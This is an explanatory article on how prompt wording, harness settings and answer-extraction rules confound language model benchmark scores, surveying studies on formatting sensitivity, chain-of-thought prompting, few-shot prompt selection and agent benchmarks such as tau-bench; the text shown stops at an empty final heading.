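# Prompt engineering as a confound in language model benchmarks

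## What does a benchmark score measure besides the model?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A benchmark tests such programs using a fixed set of questions with known answers and a rule for marking the replies. GSM8K, one of the best known, has 1,319 school-level math word problems in its test set, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. An evaluator gives a model the questions and reports the share it answers correctly. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, companies use them to choose products, and government institutes consult them when they judge what a system could do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice that the US standards agency issued in January 2026, calls such tests "a common measurement instrument" but says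 that consistent practices for them "are only beginning to emerge".

A benchmark score depends on the prompt as well as the model, although it is usually presented as a property of the model alone. The prompt is all the text the model receives, including instructions, worked examples and format rules. Prompt engineering is the work of writing a prompt, testing it and settling on a final version, and the person or team who does it is the prompt author. A good prompt can raise a score considerably, so when two models' prompt authors differ in skill or patience, the gap between the models' scores partly reflects that difference.

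### From question to score

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, describe a prompt as the sum of instructions, optional examples and the question. Evaluators who use the same questions still differ in the rest of the prompt. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares the prompts for GPQA-Diamond in four public code libraries. EleutherAI's prompt ends with "Let's think step by step". The prompt in OpenAI's simple-evals also includes an instruction to think step by step, and it specifies an exact format for the last line of the reply. Groq's openbench specifies the same format for the last line but doesn't include an instruction to think. The prompt in the library for OpenAI's gpt-oss models includes only an instruction to give the letter of the chosen option.

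The prompt then passes to the harness (also called a scaffold), the software around the model that sends prompts, keeps memory, offers tools and reads answers. The harness does little for a multiple-choice question but far more for a task with many steps, such as fixing a bug in a large program. In such tasks, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the harness assembles what the model sees at each step, carries out the model's tool calls, handles errors, condenses the growing record, and decides when to stop.

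A benchmark score can depend mostly on a routine setting. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one small open model, Qwen3-8B, on GSM8K and changed only the maximum length of its replies. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. At the eight-token limit, the harness cut off every reply, nearly always before the answer.

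A benchmark score also depends on how the evaluator's software extracts the answer from each reply before comparing it with the correct one. The software often uses a simple pattern, such as "take the last number". Verma scored the same set of replies with three extraction rules. The last-number rule gave 90.37%, a rule that looked for the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%, and a looser rule that searched for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%.

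The score is the average of these marks. Sadjoli and colleagues give a formula for it that includes the prompt but not the harness, while Zhang and colleagues, who study multi-step tasks, write the score as a function of model and harness. Combining the two gives:

S(M, P, H, J) = (1/n) · Σᵢ J(aᵢ, H(M, P(xᵢ)))

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n questions and aᵢ is its correct answer. P places the question in a prompt. H, the harness, runs the model M on that prompt and returns an output. J, the scoring rule, extracts an answer from the output and returns 1 if it matches aᵢ and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average of these values over the n questions, usually reported as a percentage.

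The score S therefore depends on P, H and J as well as the model M, but a public ranking that lists only M and S omits the other three. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and reached a similar nested formula. They concluded that any score is conditional on the whole pipeline that produced it.

### One question under three prompts

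An invented example shows what a prompt can contribute to a score. The correct answer to "How many primes lie between 20 and 40?" is four: 23, 29, 31 and 37.

Suppose the author sends only the question. The model then has to recall what a prime is, find a method, carry it out and count, and the prompt doesn't specify whether to write out any of these steps. A model that answers immediately may well output five because it wrongly counts 39 (3 × 13) as prime.

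Now the author adds "Reason step by step before you answer." This changes the form of the reply. The model writes down candidates and checks them one by one, and each line becomes part of the text it continues from. The added sentence contains no fact about primes. It is general advice to work the answer out in writing, which would suit almost any calculation, and the method still comes from the model.

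In the last version the author writes: "Test each number for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, and count the numbers that none of them divides." This is a different kind of addition, because the author has solved the hard part by working out which divisors suffice. Those three are enough because any composite number below 49 has a prime factor smaller than 7. Only routine work remains. Removing the even numbers between 20 and 40 leaves ten. Testing for 3 removes 21, 27, 33 and 39, and testing for 5 removes 25 and 35, which leaves four.

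Changing the range shows whether the knowledge came from the model or the prompt. There are nine primes between 20 and 60, but the same instruction yields ten, because 49 is 7 × 7 and passes all three divisibility tests. A model that understood why the instruction worked would add 7 to the list of divisors, while one that only followed it would count 49 as prime. On the original question, however, a correct answer scores 1 under any of the three prompts, whether the model found the method or was given it.

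Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out what a model can do at test time through prompts, harnesses or settings. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, lists techniques such as using prompts that encourage a model to break a task into parts, giving it access to tools, and generating several answers and choosing the best. The institute describes the work as "part science, part craft". Asking a model to reason step by step is purely elicitation, while giving it the divisibility rule also supplies a strategy. Strategy belongs to the wider category of assistance, which includes any information, practice, feedback, tool or time that a test taker receives.

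### Worked examples and written reasoning

Authors can also help the model by including solved questions in the prompt, called few-shot examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested the model with only an instruction (zero-shot), with one solved question added (one-shot), and with typically 10 to 100 added (few-shot). On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% respectively, though its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stayed the same.

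Examples in a prompt can help a model without teaching it the subject. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, and performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. They found that the examples helped largely by showing which answers were possible, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out the reply.

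Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added reasoning to the examples in the prompt. In one example, a man with five tennis balls buys two cans of three. An ordinary example would give only the answer, 11, but theirs first explains that two cans of three make six, and that five and six make eleven. Models shown such examples wrote out their own reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K. The team wrote its eight examples by hand. When two other co-authors independently wrote reasoning for the same eight problems, the scores varied with the writer, though every version beat the prompt without reasoning by a wide margin.

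Additions to the prompt that greatly helped those older models can lower the scores of newer ones. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested recent open models on mathematics and found that worked examples mainly helped the models format their answers as expected and did not improve their reasoning. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that examples taken from the benchmark's own data significantly lowered the scores of models specialized in reasoning, and that a plain request to think step by step gave them only marginal gains. Its explanation is that such models already reason well, so examples add little guidance, and having to imitate their style and format distracts the models from the problem.

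### Unequal help and unequal fit

A confound is a difference between compared conditions, other than the cause under study, that could produce the result. If patients on a new drug also get better nursing, either the drug or the nursing could explain their quicker recovery. In a benchmark comparison, the cause under study is the model, and the prompt can be a confound in two ways.

A benchmark score also reflects how much help the prompt gives, which can differ between models. Suppose model A receives the prime question with the divisibility rule, model B receives it without the rule, and only A answers correctly. This doesn't establish whether A is better at arithmetic, since B might have done as well with the same instruction. An author who has spent months with one model and an afternoon with its rival will write prompts of different quality without intending to. The same problem arises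 when people take the test to provide a baseline and get more or less explanation or practice than the model did.

The other is unequal fit, where every model receives the same prompt but it suits one of them better. Suppose the author adds "Reply with the number only" to the prime question. A reasoning model, which generates a chain of thought internally before it replies, can still work through the candidates. A model that works only in its visible reply no longer has room to do so, so the same instruction hurts it far more. Developers are aware of such differences even among their own models. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises that its o-series reasoning models and its GPT models "require different prompts".

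Harness settings can also be unsuited to a particular model. One benchmark in the audit by Berriche and colleagues cut off every model's reply at the first line break. This hurt only one of the ten models, Qwen3.6, which reasons before answering and reached a line break before giving an answer, so the benchmark recorded empty replies. Letting the model finish and removing its reasoning before extracting the answer raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

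That was a malfunction, but the fit between prompt and model can also matter when everything works as designed. Sadjoli and colleagues tested five models released in 2024 with a shared prompt, then used an automated search to tune the instructions for each model. The top-ranked model changed on both GSM8K and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The researchers did not repeat the search, so chance may explain some of the changes in ranking.

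A newer example comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in the result. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, and its makers chose a generic harness to make comparisons fairer. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness, and 38.3% when the company retained the model's private reasoning between moves and summarized old history instead of discarding it. The model had trained with both features, so the complaint that the generic harness suits it poorly is credible. But OpenAI reported no rival's score with equally favorable settings, and until someone runs that test, critics can object that GPT-5.6 Sol received more help than its rivals.

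Unequal help and unequal fit are hard to remove together. Giving every model the same prompt rules out unequal help in the prompt, but that prompt may still suit some models better than others. Tailoring a prompt to each model can fix this, but the result then depends partly on the skill of whoever tailors the prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty statistically as an interaction between model and harness, in which the same change to the harness produces different gains for different models. For example, a harness that makes a model check its own work helps an overconfident model more than a cautious one.

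### Leaked questions and chance

Two other faults of benchmarks are easy to mistake for this one. The first is contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. A model that has seen the prime question with its answer may reply "four" from memory, however poor the prompt. Brown and colleagues searched for such overlaps in 2020, judged the effect minimal on most of their datasets, and withheld or flagged results on a few. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, points out that evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping the questions or the answers private. This does not correct for differences in prompts. If model A gets the divisibility rule and model B does not, the comparison is just as unfair on a range of numbers that nobody has ever asked about.

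Random variation also affects benchmark scores. Models usually choose each token partly by chance, and the International Network warns that even with this randomness turned off, technical details of how a provider processes requests can change the output. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and settings and got average scores from 74% to 80%. Runs with a single prompt and fixed settings varied over about the same range, so the different prompts and settings may not have caused the spread. Variation of this size is unsurprising because, at 77% accuracy on 198 questions, chance alone gives a single run a standard error of up to three percentage points.

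More questions and repeated runs shrink that error, but they do not reduce a confound. With a million questions about primes, an evaluator could measure the gap between a model that has the divisibility rule and one that lacks it to within a small fraction of a point, but would still not know how much of the gap was due to the rule.

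## How much can the prompt alone change a score?

Researchers measure a prompt's effect by changing only the text around the questions and keeping the model, questions and scoring rule fixed. They usually report the spread, which is the highest score minus the lowest across the prompts they tried. If twelve prompts give a model scores ranging from 61% to 70%, the spread is nine percentage points. Adding prompts can widen the spread but cannot narrow it, because the earlier scores still count. A spread over 10 prompts is therefore not comparable with one over 300, and neither shows how far a typical prompt's score is from the average.

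### Colons, capitals and spaces

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) studied formatting changes that don't alter a prompt's meaning. The researchers wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts by varying capital letters, spaces, option numbering and the punctuation after a label, so that "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE:" or "Passage -". They kept the instruction and few-shot examples the same. The study tested three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

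With ten random prompt layouts per task, the median spread between the best and worst scores was 7.5 points across models and numbers of examples. In a search of 320 layouts for the best and worst, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, while Llama 2 70B had a median of 17 and a maximum of 88, though the two models were scored by different methods. In one task, the model had to choose which of four types of stereotype a short passage contained. Accuracy was 4.3% with colons after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without them. Blind guessing would give about 25%, so the colons probably steered the model toward particular wrong answers.

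Prompt authors can learn little from these results about how to lay out a prompt, so finding a good layout is mostly a matter of luck or persistence. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another, and an author could not reliably improve a layout step by step. Sclar and colleagues tested series of three layouts, each one small change away from the last. Accuracy rose or fell steadily in only about a third of the series, which is what a random order would produce.

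### Three versions of one test

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public ranking of open models noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. The company's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation software. Hugging Face tested eight models with three programs. LLaMA 65B scored 63.6% with the program by MMLU's creators, 63.7% with Stanford's HELM, and 48.8% with EleutherAI's harness.

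The prompts were nearly identical. EleutherAI's left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The scoring rules differed more:

- The original program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest as its answer.
- HELM takes whatever the model would actually write next, so a model that prefers some other word gets no credit.
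- EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it.

The 15-point gap does not measure the effect of the prompt alone, because the scoring rule also changed. The scoring rule probably accounts for most of the gap, since the original program and HELM also used slightly different prompts and their scores still agreed within 2.4 points for every model. EleutherAI's version lowered the scores of the strongest models and raised those of the weakest, such as GPT-NeoX-20B, which went from 26.2% to 33.3%. It also placed Falcon-40B ahead of LLaMA 65B. Contributors to the harness soon changed its MMLU test to match the original, but Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still described published MMLU scores as hard to compare. The group started a leaderboard with standardized prompts that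 anyone can read in full.

### "Please" and "I order you"

Most evaluators ask each question once or a few times, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a prompt from chance. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions 100 times under each of four prompts. The baseline prompt specified a reply format, and one variant dropped it. The other two opened with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question".

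On some questions, the politeness of the prompt greatly changed GPT-4o's accuracy. It was right 61 percentage points more often after "Please" than after "I order you" on one question, and 63 points more often after "I order you" on another. These were the largest gaps in each direction among 198 questions, but with 100 runs for each prompt, chance can't plausibly explain them. Nobody could have predicted which opening would do better on which questions. Over the whole benchmark, the gains and losses cancelled out, leaving no significant difference between the two openings for GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini did about six points better with "Please", but only under the most lenient of three standards for a correct answer.

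The standard for passing a question affected the score more than politeness did. Meincke and colleagues used three standards, which required the model to answer correctly in all 100 runs, in at least 90, or in at least 51. With the same baseline prompt, GPT-4o passed about 30% of the questions under the strictest standard, 36% under the middle one and 47% under the most lenient.

The effect of specifying a reply format also depended on the standard. Without that instruction, the strict pass rate fell by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini, while the pass rate did not change significantly when 51 correct runs were enough to pass. The instruction seems to have made the models more consistent without enabling them to solve more of the problems. However, a model can fail the strict standard through either a single wrong answer in 100 runs or a single correct reply that the scoring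 software fails to read, and software has more trouble reading replies that follow no set format.

### Correct answers marked wrong

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the sensitivity reported in earlier work comes from scoring errors of this kind. For example, if the correct answer to a question about a story is "50 years", a model might reply "50 years" under one prompt and "Fifty years" under another. F1, a common scoring rule for such questions, compares the words in the reply with those in the reference answer. Half the words in "Fifty years" appear in the reference, and half the reference's words appear in the reply, so the second reply scores 0.5 instead of 1, even though the new prompt changed only the wording of the answer.

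Multiple-choice tests can go wrong in a similar way when software compares the probabilities of the answer letters instead of checking the model's reply. One of the prompts used by Hua and colleagues tells the model to answer in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so its probabilities of beginning with A, B, C or D may have little to do with the option it would have chosen.

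To find out how often this happens, the team ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each. The prompts differed in wording, layout and the requested form of reply. The team scored the replies both with the usual rules and with a judge, a second language model used to check each reply against the question and the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% and 90% under the usual rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points across prompts. With the judge, it averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. Three students marked a sample of the replies by hand and largely agreed with the judge.

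An evaluator can sometimes get stable scores without a judge model. On MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems, the usual scoring software simplifies mathematical expressions before comparing them, and its scores were about as stable across prompts as the judge's.

This casts doubt on some of the older findings. When Hua and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat, using the judge reduced the standard deviation across prompts from 14 points to 1.8 and raised the average score from 37% to 56%. Sclar and colleagues had tested a close relative of that model, and they scored it by comparing probabilities or matching the start of the reply, the kinds of rule that Hua and colleagues criticize. Their results also varied with the rule. A single small change of layout moved accuracy by five points or more in 24% of cases when they matched the start of the reply, but in only 11% when they compared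 probabilities. Still, the newer experiment can't account for all of the older spreads, because most of the models that Sclar and colleagues tested had no training in following instructions, and Hua and colleagues tested only models that had.

Scores still depend somewhat on the prompt under better scoring. On ARC-Challenge, the seven models' standard deviations across prompts ranged from about half a point to two points with the judge. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of one point corresponds to a spread of about three points over 12 prompts. That is much smaller than 65 points, but developers often advertise leads of less than three points.

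Individual answers were much less stable than averages. According to the students' marks, 73% of the sampled questions got the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 prompts. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge but only 52% on the harder GPQA-Diamond. As with politeness, most of the switches between right and wrong cancelled out in the average. Prompt wording is therefore less of a concern for an evaluator who wants one score for a large benchmark than for one who relies on a short test.

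### Do better models depend less on the prompt?

Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are less sensitive to prompts than their reputation suggests. Other recent measurements are less favorable. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still treats prompt sensitivity as well documented, although the 45-point gap it cites between the best and worst prompts is for Llama 2 70B Chat, a 2023 model.

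Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character that separates one few-shot example from the next, trying 30 options that included commas, hash signs and line breaks. MMLU scores moved by 18 to 29 points for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B was no steadier than the 8B version. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" as the separator and 33.0% with "?". Its average over the 30 characters was 69.3%, so the 46-point spread mostly reflects one outlier, the question mark, which few evaluators would choose. Line breaks, a far more natural choice, worked well. Telling the model which separator to expect also helped, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14 points.

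*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tests four kinds of change to the text of six multiple-choice benchmarks: errors (typos, missing words or stray spaces); padding with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks; added text such as a persona or an emotional appeal; and paraphrases of the question. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks.

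| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

More capable models are less sensitive to padding. Adding five quotation marks at each end of the prompt halved Llama 3.1 8B's score but lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than two points. Typos lowered every model's score by a similar amount, but the default setting put them in roughly half the words, and no careful author would send a prompt like that. Padding, added text and paraphrase are more relevant when comparing prompts that competent people might write.

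GPT-5 is an exception. It lost about five points from added text and nearly six from a paraphrase. But its score also fell by about four points after each of three very different changes: a persona, merged words and spaces around punctuation. This looks more like a difference between runs than a response to wording, and Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. It scored 74.0% on the unaltered questions, well behind the much smaller Qwen3 32B at 81.5%, so this set-up did not show its full ability. The software accepted an answer only inside a specified tag, so it may have made the kind of misreadings that Hua and colleagues describe, particularly with small models that follow instructions less reliably. Both commercial models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

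Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's marks comes from the prompt and how much from the questions. Let pᵢ be the share of prompt versions under which the model answers question i correctly. The variance of all the marks is then

Var = Varᵢ(pᵢ) + meanᵢ[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

Varᵢ(pᵢ) is large when some questions are consistently harder than others. The mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is large when the model's answer to the same question switches between right and wrong as the prompt changes. The model's brittleness is this second term divided by the sum of the two. For example, if a test has two questions, and the model always gets one right and gets the other right under half the prompts, the terms are 0.0625 and 0.125, so the brittleness is two-thirds.

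Brittleness was around half for most of the open models and somewhat over a quarter for the commercial ones. These are upper limits because each condition was run only once, so the effect of a prompt can't be separated from chance. A model can also have high brittleness and a stable score, since switches in opposite directions cancel out, as Meincke and colleagues found.

### Reasoning models and longer tasks

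Asking a model to reason in writing used to be one of the most valuable additions to a prompt. On GPQA-Diamond, "Think step by step" raised the average accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 13.5 points and of Claude Sonnet 3.5 by 11.7 (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, 2025). The effect was small for reasoning models, which need no such request, with o3-mini and o4-mini gaining about three points and Gemini 2.5 Flash losing 3.3. The larger gains overstate what the phrase adds, because the comparison prompt told the model to answer without thinking, and many older models write out some reasoning unless told not to.

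As in the earlier report, the average doesn't show the full effect. When a pass required a correct answer in all 25 runs, the same phrase lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 13 points. So the prompt can still matter to a user who needs a reasoning model to be right every time, even where it hardly changes the benchmark average.

Recent work still reports very large effects, though the model's reasoning is not always the cause. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a test of mathematics in Bangla, reports that Qwen3-32B scored 14.0% with a standard prompt and 76.3% with one that asked for a chain of thought. It attributes the low score to weak reasoning, but Qwen3-32B can reason at length without being asked, and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 96.1% with the standard prompt. The same pattern would appear if the software cut off replies or could not read them, so the result is poor evidence that the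 prompt changed the model's ability by 62 points.

Chain-of-thought prompting also gives limited protection against errors in the question. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), a chain-of-thought prompt raised GPT-4o's score on 100 GSM8K problems from 42% to 90%, but swapping some letters in the problems lowered it to 70%. Romanou and colleagues found that chain of thought reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from damaged words only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

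Coding scores are more fragile than multiple-choice scores because a small copying error can ruin the whole answer. When Romanou and colleagues split words in the prompts of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, the open models they tested copied the broken names into their programs. The logic was often sound, but a variable called "numbe r" stops a program from running, and scores fell almost to zero. More lenient grading would not help, because the programs do fail.

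Epoch AI considers the prompt's effect small for modern reasoning models on simple tests such as GPQA-Diamond, but potentially large on tasks in which a model takes many steps and uses tools. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, changing only the harness shifted GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. A harness includes more than prompts, so these figures do not isolate the prompt's effect.

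## When does a carefully written prompt measure its author's skill?

Colons and stray spaces in a prompt can change a score by many points, even though they carry no knowledge of the subject. A careful author usually adds some of that knowledge to the prompt, so part of the score comes from the author. How much this matters depends on what the author added and what the benchmark is meant to test.

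### How an author's knowledge reaches the score

There are at least five ways a carefully written prompt can measure its author's skill. The examples below use a slightly ambiguous question, "How many primes lie between 23 and 37?" The answer is two (29 and 31), or four if the endpoints count.

| What the author does | Example | Does it replace the tested ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifies the task | "Include both ends" | Only if working out the task is part of the test |
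| Fixes the format | "Put the number alone on the last line" | Only if the test is about following formats |
| Supplies a strategy or domain knowledge | "Test for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5" | Yes, if the model was supposed to find the method |
| Chooses among prompts by their test scores | Tries 50 wordings and keeps the best | Partly, because the answer key has guided the choice |
| Steers the model over repeated attempts | "Try again" after each wrong count | Yes, because the author does the checking |

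Clarifying the task usually makes a benchmark fairer, since a model can misread an unclear question without making a mistake in arithmetic. But the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, and players have to work out the goal themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists this among the abilities the games test, so a prompt that stated the goal would do part of the test for the model.

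Some benchmarks also give the model a procedure and test whether it can carry it out, so the procedure is part of the question. A divisibility rule in the prompt substitutes for the model's ability only if a correct answer is supposed to show that the model can find such a rule.

### Buying skill

François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks, made the general argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that high skill at one task is weak evidence of intelligence, because an experimenter can produce any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. For example, a programmer can write down the right reply to every position in tic-tac-toe. The resulting program never loses, but its record is evidence of how well the programmer understands the game, and the program would be useless on a four-by-four board.

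Chollet therefore proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a system gets more credit when a task is less like anything it has met, and less credit when it started with more knowledge and practice. The developer's experience also counts, and Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalization" for handling situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before.

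Developers can put their own knowledge into a prompt, just as they can build it into other parts of a system. Two systems with equal scores can therefore differ in how much of the skill their developers supplied. Using prompts this way is legitimate, and a company that wants a working product has good reason to do it.

### Teaching a model to stack blocks

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, measured how much knowledge an author has to supply before a prompt helps. They used Blocksworld, a standard planning test in which the solver moves blocks one at a time into a specified arrangement. In the easiest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the required order.

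The team tested increasingly specific prompts on the same 261 stacking problems. The worked examples in the prompts had two or three blocks, while the test problems had three to 20.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| How to check any plan, with an example | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
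| A method for every block problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Solved stacking problems, no reasoning | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| A method for stacking problems only | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

General advice and solved problems without explanations helped little. The large gains came when the prompt's author wrote out a method. Stechly and colleagues conclude that only the narrowest prompt gives anything like the full gain, but the broader method did better in their tests than this suggests. GPT-4 reached 51.3% with it, and Claude 3 Opus did better with it than with the narrow one.

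Their evidence on taller stacks is stronger. With every prompt the team used, accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. The method is the same for three blocks as for 20, so a model that had learned it from the prompt should have lost much less accuracy. Someone who wrote such a prompt would expect it to work on every stacking problem, but it worked only on those that resembled the examples.

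Small errors that add up over a long solution could produce the same decline. The researchers checked this with a different task, simplifying long expressions of one-digit numbers. Every model they tested got all 118 possible single steps right, but GPT-4 Turbo still failed on longer expressions. Arithmetic errors are therefore an unlikely cause, though a model could still lose its place in a long expression.

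Another of their tasks shows the risk of crediting the author too quickly. The model had to join the last letters of several words, so that "Craig Alice" gives "ge". GPT-4 Turbo scored 10.0% without help and 51.1% with handwritten examples of the reasoning. It scored 52.5% with only "Let's think step by step", and 48.2% with examples whose reasoning was wrong. A phrase that anyone could add therefore did as well as handwritten examples that seemed to teach a method.

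These models date from 2023 and 2024. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the Game of 24, where the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. Leading models imitated the style of worked examples and often missed the solution. Models trained to reason at length before answering have since made much of this advice unnecessary, so the percentages don't indicate how well current models can plan, but they are still a clear example of an author's method being mistaken for a model's ability.

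### An airline's help desk

Longer tasks leave more room for advice in the prompt. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, a benchmark in which the model plays a customer service agent who talks to simulated customers, looks up and changes their bookings, and has to follow a long company policy. Anthropic gave the model a prompt optimized for the airline tasks and a "think" tool, which only provides a place to write down reasoning between actions. The success rate on those tasks rose from 0.370 to 0.570.

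Anthropic also tested intermediate conditions. Its detailed results, which put the two ends slightly further apart, include the chance of succeeding in all of five trials at the same task:

| Condition | One trial | Five out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.332 | 0.100 |
| "Think" tool | 0.404 | 0.100 |
| Extended thinking | 0.412 | 0.160 |
| "Think" tool and optimized prompt | 0.584 | 0.340 |

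The tool alone added seven percentage points, about as much as extended thinking, Claude's built-in option to reason before it replies. The prompt added another 18. It told the model to list the rules that applied to the current request before acting, and gave examples of how to reason about customers' requests. The tool alone did not improve the score on the stricter measure, but adding the prompt more than tripled that score. Anthropic did not test the prompt without the tool, so the 18-point gain may depend on having both.

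On τ-bench's retail tasks, where the policy is easier to navigate, the tool raised the rate from 0.783 to 0.812 with no added guidance. The prompt author's advice helped most where the policy was hard, which is also where a test of policy-following can measure the most. An airline that wanted to use Claude would write such a prompt anyway, so 0.570 is the useful figure for that airline. The results near 0.41 are better evidence of how well Claude works through a difficult policy on its own. Anthropic reports no separate score on requests that the prompt's author had not seen.

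*Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a Princeton University page, describes tasks in the benchmark whose answer keys contradict the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. A prompt that makes the model follow the policy should lose points on such tasks, so they are unlikely to explain the gain unless the author tuned the prompt to them.

Worked examples can also put test questions in the prompt. In December 2025 the maintainers of Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed every result for an agent that used few-shot examples, because the agent's example file contained questions from the test set.

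### Picking the winner

An author can raise a score without knowing anything about the subject, by trying many prompts and keeping the best. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) studied how this affects the claim that a model can learn a task from a few examples. Earlier work, including the GPT-3 paper, put only a few solved questions in the prompt but used many more to decide how to phrase it. Perez and colleagues call this "tuned" few-shot learning. In "true" few-shot learning, the author must choose the prompt using only the examples it contains.

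They compared the two on 41 kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces, using about 12 candidate wordings for each kind and nine models, from a small version of GPT-2 to GPT-3. The true few-shot author had five solved examples. One way to choose a wording was cross-validation, which puts four examples in the prompt, tests the model on the fifth, and repeats this until each example has been the test question once.

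When Perez and colleagues used five examples to choose a prompt wording, it scored 5 to 7 points below the best wording, which they identified with additional labeled questions. Choosing this way closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

How a prompt's wording was chosen could also matter more than which model was used. A smaller model with the best wording often beat a larger one whose wording was chosen using five labeled examples. If one developer could use many labeled examples to choose a prompt and another only a few, a ranking could therefore put the wrong model first, even if both reported a "five-shot" score.

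When an author selects the best of several prompts and reports its score on the same questions used to select it, part of the gain can be luck, which disappears on new questions. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and each gets one run on GPQA-Diamond, where chance gives a standard error of about three points. If their errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 4.6 points, above the model's true accuracy. In practice the gain from luck is smaller, because all ten prompts are tested on the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones.

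### The horse and the questioner

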